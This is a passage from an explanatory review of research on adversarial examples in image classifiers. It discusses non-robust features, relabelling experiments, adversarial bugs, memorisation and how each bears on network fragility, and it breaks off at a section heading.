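| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after a shift of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
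| Best possible combination | 99.95% | 0.6% |

The best way to combine the evidence is to weight each piece by how strongly it favours one class. On a typical input, the weak features together count about six times as much as the strong one.

Nothing in these rules depends on any particular training example, so memorisation plays no part. Unlimited data wouldn't help either, because it would lead to the best possible combination, which is fragile. The example also supplies what was missing from the earlier linear one, a reason for training to rely on directions with thin margins. (Rajput's nuisance variable becomes a set of weak features like these when it is spread thinly over many pixels.)

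Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean error rate of δ has an accuracy of at most 19δ under this attack, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy is at most 19% accurate when attacked. This is because the attack makes a positive input with the right strong feature look exactly like a natural negative input with the wrong one. Natural inputs with the wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 1% error must get at least 80% of them right. It therefore misclassifies at least 80% of the attacked inputs that look like them.

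The same shift also fools other classifiers trained on separate samples from this distribution, because they all learn to rely on the weak features.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier of MNIST digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a fairly robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. With a finite training set, though, some of the weak correlations may be due to chance.

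Stutz and colleagues object that the attacked inputs in this kind of example are not proper adversarial examples, because their definition requires the original label to remain the most likely one. With 10,000 weak features, the odds after the attack are typically more than three million to one in favour of the other class, even when the strong feature matches the original label. The attack fools the classifier only if the correct label is the one a person would give based on the strong feature. Ilyas and colleagues largely accept this. They call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, because people choose a notion of similarity in which the weak features shouldn't count.

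Another objection is that real images may not force a choice between accuracy and robustness. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), by Yang and colleagues, finds that image classes are well separated and concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. But classes can be well separated in a sample even when the features are weak. In the artificial data, practically any two inputs differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is 50 times the attacker's shift, yet no classifier is both highly accurate and robust.

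Human vision is better evidence that accurate and robust image classifiers exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle patterns that people ignore. In any case, the non-robust-features account doesn't depend on a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and robust, but ordinary training produces an equally accurate, fragile one that also uses a brittle feature.

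### A robust dataset and a non-robust one

If fragility comes from patterns in the data, removing those patterns should make ordinary training produce a more robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. Nobody can list the non-robust features of a photograph, so they used an adversarially trained network to filter them out.

For each training photograph, they took a second photograph at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the original. They gave the new image the original's label. Because the second photograph was chosen without regard to that label, only features that the robust network uses should predict the label in the new dataset.

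They then built a non-robust dataset in the same way, using an ordinary network as the filter. Its images still looked like the randomly chosen photographs, so their labels appeared to be wrong. The table shows how 50-layer networks performed on the normal test set, with perturbation budgets measured in the L2 norm.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
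|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust dataset | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset raised robust accuracy at the smaller perturbation budget from about 4% to 48%. Cleaner labels can't explain the improvement, because each new image kept the original's label, including any mistakes. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) use this result to argue against any claim that a component of training, such as batch normalisation or gradient descent, makes networks fragile regardless of the data.

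A network trained on the robust dataset is still far more fragile than an adversarially trained one, partly because the altered training images differ from normal test images. At a budget of 0.25, robust accuracy was 77% on the altered training images, 62% on test images altered in the same way and 48% on normal test images. Ilyas and colleagues checked the 48% figure with up to 2,500 attack steps and with a second loss function, and it barely changed. Both checks used gradient-based attacks, so they could miss adversarial examples that another kind of attack would find.

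The experiment also depended indirectly on adversarial training, which produced the filter. The result shows that changing only the data can make ordinary training produce a more robust network, but it does not show that anyone could find the right change without already having a robust network.

The non-robust dataset gave the more surprising result, because a network trained on it classified normal photographs with 87.68% accuracy even though the visible content of the training images was unrelated to their labels. Ilyas and colleagues got similar results with networks whose design differed from the filter's, so the images don't merely encode the filter's weights. But when they started from random noise instead of photographs, accuracy fell to 45.60%, perhaps because the resulting images were so unlike real ones.

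### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues set no explicit limit on how far an image could change when they built the non-robust dataset, but in their experiment with wrong labels they kept each change small, with an L2 norm of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10. They used projected gradient descent to make an ordinary network assign each training image to a target class, relabelled the image with that class, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.

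They chose the targets in two ways. In the random set, each target was equally likely to be any of the classes. In the shifted set, the target was always the next class in the list, so all cats became "deer" and all deer became "dog". They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects, with a budget of 3. The new networks had these accuracies on clean, correctly labelled test images:

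| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted set | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11% |

In the random set, the visible content of an image is unrelated to its label. In the shifted set it is misleading, because a network that learned to label cat-shaped things "deer" would get every clean cat wrong. The images labelled "cat" in that set are pictures of birds with faint perturbations added, so the network can classify clean cats correctly only if it learns to recognise cats from those perturbations.

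Ilyas and colleagues measured how often the network followed the misleading rule. On clean CIFAR-10 test images, it gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the next label in the list, as the rule predicts, 16.2% of the time. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, these figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Perturbations within the budget hardly change such a network's answer, so they add little that predicts the target, and the new network relies on the visible content.

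The results also held on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected to check whether years of reuse had made the original too easy. Networks trained on the random and shifted sets scored 55% and 44% on it.

Since the random set draws its targets from all the classes, about a tenth of its CIFAR-10 images keep their correct label. Those images are not what makes the experiment work. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, allowed only wrong labels and still obtained 77.1% on CIFAR-10 with a different network. They also tried other datasets, attacks that change only a few pixels, and images of random noise in place of photographs:

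| Dataset | L2 attack, random target | L2 attack, next class | Few pixels, random target | Few pixels, next class | L2 attack on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 28.4% | 0.7% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 10.5% | 1.3% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 54.9% | 16.8% | 10.2% |

The effect is widespread but not universal. A network trained on perturbations of a few pixels learned a good deal about CIFAR-10 but nothing about Fashion-MNIST. With next-class labels on MNIST, the new network got almost every test image wrong. For CIFAR-10, a network trained on noise images with perturbations did no better than guessing. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise is too unlike photographs for the network to apply what it learns from one to the other.

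### Leaked robust features

A perturbation might also contain a faint trace of robust features. If so, the new network could have learned about cats from ordinary, visible properties of cats that the attack had slightly strengthened. Goh (2019) tested this possibility in *Robust Feature Leakage*.

Engstrom and colleagues explain how it could happen with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attacker who can move it by only 0.1 can't reverse it, so the feature is robust. In a random set, the attack moves the feature slightly towards each image's new label:

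| Image | New label | Feature after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 1.1 |
| Cat | Dog | 0.9 |
| Dog | Cat | −0.9 |
| Dog | Dog | −1.1 |

Before the attack, the feature was uncorrelated with the new labels. Afterwards, it averages 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog", so a network can learn the correct link between the feature and the label. If every label is swapped, as in the shifted set, only the two middle rows remain, and the feature is 0.9 for images labelled "dog" and −0.9 for those labelled "cat". A network that relies on it will then get clean images wrong.

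To estimate the leak, Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10, took its ten linear features, one per class, and verified mathematically that they were robust. Goh then trained a second linear classifier on the mislabelled images, using only those ten features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on clean test images when trained on the random set and 6.81% when trained on the shifted set.

Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% is the accuracy for Restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the network scored 63.3%. If we subtract from each figure the 10% that guessing would give, the robust features account for 13.5 of 53.3 points, or about a quarter. Goh calls this a weak lower bound, because nonlinear robust features might reveal more leakage. On the other hand, a classifier limited to robust features shows that they were available, but not that the full network used them.

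One of Ilyas and colleagues' own controls also suggests some leakage. When an adversarially trained network supplied the perturbations for the random set, the new network still reached 25.2% accuracy. Such a network relies mainly on robust features, so the perturbations it supplies probably strengthen those features.

Engstrom and colleagues agree that the concern is valid for the random set and say it was one reason they created the shifted set. Leaked robust features can't explain the result on the shifted set. Those features gave below-chance accuracy on clean images, as expected if they pointed towards the wrong class, while the full network reached 43.7%. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of that accuracy.

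Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) raised a gap in the definitions that the shifted set also helps address. A feature can count as useful and non-robust merely because it is the sum of a robust pattern that predicts the label and a fragile pattern that predicts nothing. Reversing the fragile part is enough to fool a classifier that uses the sum. But if the attack had worked this way, a network trained on the shifted set would have connected the robust part with the wrong label and failed on clean images. The trained networks succeeded, so the patterns that the attack reversed must have been predictive themselves.

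Non-robust features may be meaningful to people, although Ilyas and colleagues describe them as incomprehensible. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* argues that perturbations contain patterns people can recognise, and offers this as a partial explanation of why networks can learn from them. A pattern can be recognisable on its own but too faint to notice when added to a photograph.

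### What the results imply about memorisation

Suppose a network's adversarial examples came only from memorised mistakes. It might have memorised one cat mislabelled as a dog, and an attack would move other pictures towards that cat and relabel them "dog". A new network trained on those pictures would learn to associate that cat's peculiarities with "dog", which would not help it recognise new dogs.

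Engstrom and colleagues make the argument more generally. Suppose the original network gives a large weight to a pattern that has no relation to the label on new images. An attacker can fool the network by making that pattern slightly positive or negative. A second network trained on the attacked images would also learn the pattern, and would do no better than guessing on the test set. Accuracy of 43.7% is therefore evidence that the perturbations include patterns that predict labels beyond the training set. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, likewise concludes that these features can't be mere overfitting to noise in one training set.

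The second network's accuracy on new images counts against memorisation. Its agreement with the first network's decisions is not enough, because perturbations can transmit memorised labels as well as real patterns. Kumano and colleagues showed this by training a small network on random points with random labels, so there was nothing to learn except the labels. They then added perturbations made for this network to fresh random noise and trained a second network on the result. With 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 noise inputs, the second network reproduced the labels of the original points with 99% accuracy, although it had not been trained on those points.

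So the same perturbation could contain both memorised details and predictive patterns, and the test accuracies don't show how much of each it contains. Engstrom and colleagues say they don't claim that every adversarial example comes from useful features, and they accept Nakkiran's adversarial bugs as real exceptions.

If many networks learn the same predictive patterns, that would also explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between them, which is hard to account for by memorisation. A perturbation that adds the faint pattern of a dog should make every network that has learned that pattern classify the image as a dog.

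Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs, training each on the shifted set from a 50-layer network and, separately, on normal images. The 50-layer network's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that learned more from the shifted set, whether or not the attack aimed at a particular wrong label. Five designs make a small sample, and some may resemble the 50-layer network more closely in every respect. But Engstrom and colleagues report that Nakkiran's non-transferring examples fit the same trend, because networks learn almost nothing useful from them.

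### Why a network can learn from perturbations

Kumano and colleagues give a mathematical explanation for two-layer networks. They assume that the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another and that training continues indefinitely. The network's boundary is then flat, and the perturbation that moves input n towards the target label tₙ = ±1 is

δₙ = ε · tₙ · v / ‖v‖, where v = Σₖ λₖ yₖ xₖ

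Here each λₖ is a positive weight. The vector v adds the training inputs of one class and subtracts those of the other, much like the perturbation in Vardi and colleagues' theorem. So a perturbation that looks like noise can be a weighted combination of all the training inputs.

When a second network trains on these images, every perturbation pushes it in the same direction, because tₙ appears in both the perturbation and the label and so cancels. The visible content of the images has random labels, so its effects mostly average out. For a test input that is weakly related to all N training inputs, the effect of the visible content shrinks like 1/N, while that of the perturbations shrinks only like 1/√N. With 10,000 images, the perturbations' effect is roughly 100 times larger, ignoring constant factors. This advantage disappears for a test input that closely resembles a few training images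 and little else.

The theory's assumptions are far from practice. It requires nearly perpendicular inputs and a perturbation budget that shrinks as the training set grows. With 50,000 images, the budget would have to be more than 200 times smaller than those in common use, again ignoring constant factors.

A second paper by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), removes both restrictions by assuming a very wide network instead. In such a network each weight barely changes during training, so nearly every neuron stays active on the same inputs as at the start. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training inputs plus a remainder, with more weight on inputs similar to the attacked one. The remainder matters less as the input dimension and the training time grow.

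The two networks then agree on any input far enough from both their decision boundaries, if the main terms of their scores have the same sign. The required width grows with the square of the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, that is over nine million hidden neurons, before accounting for constant factors and training time. In a simulation with 100-dimensional data, however, 100 neurons were enough.

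These theorems explain how a second network can copy the first network's decisions, but they hold for any labels, including random ones, so they don't show that the copied decisions reflect real patterns. They also describe blends of raw training images, whereas deep networks may respond to more abstract features.

### A mismatch of distances

Ilyas and colleagues use a simple Gaussian model to explain where non-robust features come from. The two classes are equally common, and the inputs of class y follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the data vary in each direction. Maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting such a model, recovers the true μ and Σ when data are unlimited. The resulting classifier is

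sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ )

This classifier gives the most weight to directions in which the class means are far apart relative to the spread of the data. It effectively measures distance with

√( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

which is known as the Mahalanobis distance. A step counts as long if it is large compared with the natural variation in that direction. The attacker's budget, however, uses ordinary Euclidean distance, in which a step of 0.1 has the same length in every direction.

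For example, suppose a broad feature has means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a faint feature has means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each mean is two standard deviations from zero, so either feature alone gives the right answer 97.7% of the time. Reversing either feature takes the same Mahalanobis distance, but reversing the faint one takes only a tenth of the Euclidean distance.

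| Classifier | Weight on broad feature | Weight on faint feature | Clean accuracy | Distance from class mean to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 4 | 40 | 99.8% | 0.20 |
| Robust version | 2.3 | 0.9 | 98.1% | 0.97 |
| Broad feature only | 1 | 0 | 97.7% | 1.00 |

The maximum-likelihood classifier is the most accurate, but the change needed to fool it on a typical input is only a fifth as large as for a classifier that ignores the faint feature.

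The robust version follows from a theorem about training against an attacker in this model. For small budgets, and with a slightly relaxed version of the attack, robust training keeps the true means but replaces Σ with

½Σ + I/λ + √( Σ/λ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the budget. The table uses 1/λ = 0.1. The formula treats every direction as if the data varied more than they really do, and it inflates the smallest variances by the largest factor. The faint feature therefore loses most of its weight. The classifier also becomes easier to interpret, because the direction in which its score rises fastest moves from 79° away from the line between the class means to 14°. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this is why the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

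They prove another theorem about how much damage an attacker can do to the maximum-likelihood model. If the attacker pays a penalty C for the squared length of the perturbation, the loss rises by

Σᵢ [ (1 + 1/(Cσᵢ − 1))² − 1 ]

where σᵢ is the variance of the data in direction i. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when all the variances are equal, so that the data's distance measure matches the attacker's up to a scale factor. With C = 2 and two directions of variance 1, the increase is 6. With variances of 1.4 and 0.6, it is about 36.

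This formula doesn't include the class means, so it measures how unlikely an attacker can make an input under its own class, not whether the classifier's answer changes. A direction with little variance makes the classifier vulnerable only if the class means differ along it, as they do for the faint feature. Off-manifold directions could contain such faint features, which would also fit the geometric account.

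In this model, a classifier becomes fragile by following the geometry of the data exactly, contrary to the complaint that training ignores that geometry. The classifier does not follow the geometry that people had in mind when they chose the attacker's perturbation budget.

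## What does the non-robust-features account leave unexplained?

Some adversarial examples fool one network but contain nothing that would help another network recognise the target class. These examples, called adversarial bugs, exist for nearly every CIFAR-10 image, and the non-robust-features account doesn't explain them. However, ordinary attacks at the standard perturbation budget rarely produce them, and removing many of them still leaves a network with almost no robust accuracy.

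Other experiments cast doubt on whether non-robust features are useful. These features depend on how a network learns and can become harmful when the images change. Both findings are consistent with the original definition, which only requires a feature to correlate with the label on natural data. It remains unclear whether memorisation causes the bugs.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, along with ten others that differed only in their random starting weights. Nakkiran then searched for small changes to images that would fool the first network but not the other ten, and tested those changes on newly trained networks that had not been used in the search.

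Nakkiran also repeated Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with shifted labels. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled images gave clean test images their true label, and how often it gave them the label of the next class in the list.

| Perturbation | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | True label | Next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
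| Non-transferring, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The non-transferring perturbations worked almost as well on the attacked network, but the new network learned only the misleading rule that cat-shaped things belong to the next class. That rule might have prevented it from learning a weak but useful pattern. Crawford and colleagues ran a fairer test with random labels, which don't teach that rule. Their new network reached 62.0% accuracy with ordinary perturbations and 11.3% with non-transferring ones, compared with 10% for guessing.

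Nakkiran suggests that ordinary attacks may include real features even when the attacks would work without them. For example, an attack that gets a network to label a dog as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes often appear against the sky. The same attack may also push the image in a random off-manifold direction that is enough to fool the network by itself.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that if features were only a faint by-product, the new network would mostly follow the visible content. In their experiment, it gave the true label far more often than the next label. Nakkiran's results support this reply only for the L2 attack, and only narrowly. Under the L∞ attack, the new network followed the visible content more often. Still, it couldn't have reached 23.7% accuracy without learning something real from the perturbations.

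Engstrom and colleagues contrast two possibilities. Adversarial examples could exploit flaws that better training would remove, or they could exploit patterns that networks use to classify images correctly. Nakkiran concludes that both are true of the same networks. Engstrom and colleagues agree, but add that removing the flaws won't make a network robust while an attacker can still reverse the patterns it uses.

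They disagree more about the definition of a non-robust feature. Nakkiran calls it vacuous, arguing that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that matches it on all natural data. The definition therefore doesn't let us distinguish a brittle pattern in the data from a flaw in the classifier, although the relabelling experiments do. Nakkiran's objection goes further than Goh's point about features that mix a robust pattern with a meaningless fragile one.

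### How often ordinary attacks find bugs

Nakkiran had to search for bugs on purpose. To find out how often an ordinary attack produces them, Crawford and colleagues trained four copies of the attacked network with different random seeds and averaged their outputs. Each successful adversarial example x′, made from an image x, gets the score

JS( f̃(x), f̃(x′) ) / (average JS between clean images of the two classes)

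Here f̃ is the averaged output and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score of 1 means the copies respond as if the image had really changed class. A score near 0 means they hardly respond, which Crawford and colleagues take as the sign of a bug.

The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.1.

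| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks on the ordinary network are bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none are at 8/255. Bugs still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran found one for 98.6% of images. However, an ordinary attack keeps raising the network's confidence in the target class until it runs out of steps, and with a large budget it does so by adding features of that class. The table therefore shows which kind of weakness the attack used, not how many of each kind exist.

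The measure assumes that copies trained from different seeds learn the same features. Crawford and colleagues cite evidence that such copies have very similar decision boundaries, especially when they are convolutional networks. But they warn that the assumption may fail where results vary a lot between training runs. A real feature that only the attacked network had learned would then look like a bug.

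Some low scores at small budgets may also come from weak features. Suppose the attacked network is 55% sure of an image and the copies are 99% sure. A slight change to a shared feature could flip the attacked network's answer but lower the copies' confidence only to 98%. The score would then be close to 0 even though the perturbation had changed a real feature.

A separate test supports the distinction. During training, Crawford and colleagues had randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the images, which encourages a network to use features that survive such changes. When they altered adversarial images in the same way, 95.1% of the ordinary ones kept the target label. Only 3.9% of those built not to transfer kept it, and 85.7% went back to the true label.

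This test used strong perturbations, with a budget of 16/255, and the search for non-transferring ones favoured images that other networks still classified correctly. Some return to the true label is therefore expected. The test also doesn't show whether the low-scoring examples that ordinary attacks find at 1/255 are equally fragile.

### Bugs and sharp loss landscapes

Crawford and colleagues also plotted the loss around adversarial images along two random directions. The loss for the target label has a sharp minimum around a bug, so a small step in almost any direction weakens the attack. Around a high-scoring adversarial example, the loss curves about as gently as it does around a natural image.

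This suggested a way to remove bugs without changing the features. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for parameters θ whose loss stays low even after the worst small change to them:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over ‖e‖ < r of L(θ + e, x, y) ]

The formula resembles adversarial training, but the change e, whose maximum size is r, applies to the parameters instead of the image. At a budget of 1/255, this method raised the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. The share of successful attacks with a score below 0.1 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%.

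At 8/255, however, robust accuracy was still below 1%. Crawford and colleagues also measured the smallest perturbation that changed enough shared features to fool each network. It averaged 0.013, or about 3/255, with or without sharpness-aware minimisation, and 0.051 after adversarial training. Flattening the loss therefore made the network less prone to bugs but left its features as fragile as before. So an attacker with the standard budget of 8/255 can defeat an ordinary network through its features alone.

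### A robust dataset without robust networks

Bugs could also have explained why ordinary training on Ilyas and colleagues' robust dataset produced networks that were much less robust than adversarially trained ones. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with an L∞ budget of 8/255, adversarial training gave 61.6% robust accuracy and ordinary training on the robust dataset gave 2.0%. At 3/255 the figures were 83.2% and 42.2%, and ordinary training on the original images gave 3.7%.

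If bugs caused the gap, most successful attacks on the network trained on the robust dataset should have low scores, but at 8/255 only 9.6% scored below 0.1. The network seemed to be relying on non-robust features again. To check, the researchers used it as the filter for another dataset, and the new images looked much more like the non-robust dataset's images than the robust one's.

One proposed explanation is that robust features contain non-robust ones. For example, a clear picture of a dog's ear also includes faint textures that occur in dog pictures, and a network trained in the ordinary way can rely on those textures, so filtering the dataset doesn't determine which of these patterns the network will use.

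Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also show, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, that the outcome depends on more than the dataset. They trained networks on one robust version of CIFAR-10 and attacked them with AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images raised robust accuracy from 8.24% to 19.49%. The higher figure is close to the 21.85% in the original experiment, which used only gradient-based attacks, so a weak attack doesn't seem to explain the original result. But at an L∞ budget of 4/255, which allows changes with an L2 size of up to 0.87, robust accuracy was only 12.37%.

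### Features that other methods don't learn

Li and colleagues mainly object that non-robust features are useful only to networks that learn from labels. In their view, a truly useful feature should help however a network learns. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to the training images of one class. A network can learn to classify by the mark, so success at classification doesn't prove that a pattern is meaningful.

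They tested this with three methods that train without labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of the same image in similar ways.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches of an image.
- Diffusion models learn to remove random noise from images.

They used each method, as well as ordinary training on labels, to train networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and divided its test accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images.

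On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any method was 0.79 with the robust dataset and 0.31 with the non-robust one. The contrast was greater on Tiny-ImageNet, where the non-robust dataset gave a ratio of 0.65 with ordinary training, 0.14 with diffusion and 0.07 with contrastive learning.

Adversarial examples also transferred well between three different designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. This is hard to explain if the perturbations depend only on the data. But part of the gap came from how Li and colleagues set up the attack. Attacks on the full contrastive objective left classification accuracy at 70.31%, while a simpler attack that only moved an image's representation away from the original left it at 33.20%. An attack on the classification loss left it at 0.78%.

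The results show that what a network learns from an image depends on its training method, but not that non-robust features fail to predict labels. Training a network to fill in missing patches does little to make it learn patterns too faint to affect its reconstruction error, and contrastive learning alters images heavily enough to destroy many faint patterns. Even so, the ratio for contrastive learning on CIFAR-10 was 0.43, which corresponds to roughly 34% accuracy, over three times chance.

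The comparison with backdoors fails for a similar reason. A backdoor works only on images to which someone has added the mark, but networks trained on non-robust features classify unaltered photographs, so those photographs must already contain the patterns.

### Useful on average, harmful on some images

Evidence from medicine supports the narrower claim that non-robust features predict labels. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images, with random target labels and a perturbation budget of 4/255. All five networks trained on the relabelled images did much better than guessing on clean test images. On tissue slides, for example, accuracy averaged over the classes was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing.

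When labels are assigned at random, the perturbations can contain traces of robust features, as Goh showed for CIFAR-10, so some of this accuracy may come from features that a doctor could see. Mouton and colleagues also trained networks adversarially to make them rely mainly on robust features. On tissue slides, this lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%, which suggests that the non-robust features had contributed to the higher accuracy.

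The ranking reversed when the researchers blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast. Average accuracy on the altered tissue slides was 24.89% for the ordinary network and 45.78% for the adversarially trained one, which also did better on three of the other four datasets. A pattern that predicts labels well in one hospital's images can therefore cause errors when the scanner or file format changes.

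Non-robust features may also mislead a network on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary ImageNet networks with 17 adversarially trained ones on 50,000 test photographs. Between 3% and 5% of the photographs fooled the ordinary network but not the adversarially trained one. Filtering out fine detail from the 2,140 such photographs in the main comparison raised the ordinary network's accuracy on them from 0% to 31.8%. The same filter lowered accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on photographs that both networks had classified correctly.

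Some recovery is inevitable because the ordinary network had got all 2,140 photographs wrong, so any change to them could only raise its accuracy on them. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was about 52%, which suggests that many were close calls. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 photographs out of the group and 873 others into it. Two ordinary networks trained from different seeds would also disagree about some photographs. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison, so one can't tell how many of the 2,140 errors come from non-robust features.

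A useful feature can be wrong about individual images. In the artificial data with 10,000 weak features, each feature pointed to the wrong class almost half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, the ordinary network correctly classified 5,002 photographs that the adversarially trained network got wrong, more than twice as many as the reverse. If non-robust features caused this difference, they helped the ordinary network more often than they hurt it.

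### Are bugs memorised mistakes?

Memorisation can make a network fragile even when the data contain no non-robust features. Nakkiran showed this with "adversarial squares", which are CIFAR-10-sized images that are all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel. A linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran gave the wrong label to 10% of the 10,000 training images and trained an 18-layer network until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip the network's answer on almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, before the network had fitted the wrong labels, the network was robust.

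Surveys of memorisation disagree about whether it contributes to adversarial vulnerability. Wei and colleagues infer that it is not responsible, because earlier work traces the vulnerability to non-robust features. This doesn't follow if there is more than one cause, and Sanyal and colleagues had already identified memorised label noise as one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) lists memorising mislabelled examples as harmful to robustness. It also describes a form of adversarial training that reduces the influence of harmful atypical examples while still fitting benign ones.

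Memorised mistakes don't seem to explain most of the bugs in real image networks. In a network trained on the standard CIFAR-10 labels, few of which are wrong, Nakkiran found bugs for almost every image, and they didn't transfer to copies trained on the same labels. The bugs do have some properties one would expect of memorised mistakes. They don't help to classify new images, and they lie in sharply curved regions, as they might if the network had bent its boundary around single examples.

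Crawford and colleagues' measure can't show whether an attack uses a feature of the data or a memorised mistake, because their copies of the network all train on the same images and labels. If every copy had memorised the same mistake, an attack that exploited it would get a high score and count as using a feature of the data.

Networks trained on separate data would help tell these cases apart. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) split the MNIST training set into halves of 30,000 images. They made adversarial examples for a network trained on one half and enlarged the perturbations to a standard size. The examples fooled a network of a different design trained on the same half 98% of the time, and a network of the same design trained on the other half 43% of the time. Random noise of the same size caused errors about 3% of the time. The perturbations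 therefore exploited something common to both halves, and probably also something specific to one of them. The specific part could be memorised labels or chance correlations between pixels and labels.

Later results on shared training data are mixed. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) varied the share of training images that two networks had in common. Greater overlap correlated with more attack transfer on CIFAR-100 (0.81) but less on CIFAR-10 (−0.43). The paper used a perturbation budget of 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255, so these results are weak evidence about faint perturbations.

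A better experiment would split CIFAR-10 in half, flip some labels at random in one half, and attack a network trained on that half with a small budget. One could then try each adversarial example on several comparison networks:

| Comparison networks that the example also fools | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Networks trained on either half | A feature of the data |
| Networks trained on the same half, with or without the flipped labels | A chance pattern in those images |
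| Only networks trained on the same half with the same flipped labels | Memorised labels |
| None | The random starting weights or another accident of training |

Examples in the last row could still depend on memorisation, if networks that fit the same wrong labels bend their decision boundaries in different places. One could test this by repeating the experiment with different shares of flipped labels and stopping some networks before they fit those labels. If memorisation causes the bugs, they should become more common as the share of flipped labels rises and rarer when training stops early.

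## Does squeezing features into few dimensions cause fragility?

A network might also be fragile because of how it stores and combines what it has learned, whether that is a memorised label or a real pattern. On one account, networks use only a small part of the information that separates two classes, so an attacker needs to change only that part. On another, networks store more features than they have dimensions, and an attacker exploits the overlap between features.

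Either mechanism can make a simple network fragile, but the evidence from image networks is mostly indirect. In one of the few direct tests, networks with a fifth as much overlap between classes in the last layer had almost the same robust accuracy, which counts against the overlap account.

### Deciding from a compressed direction

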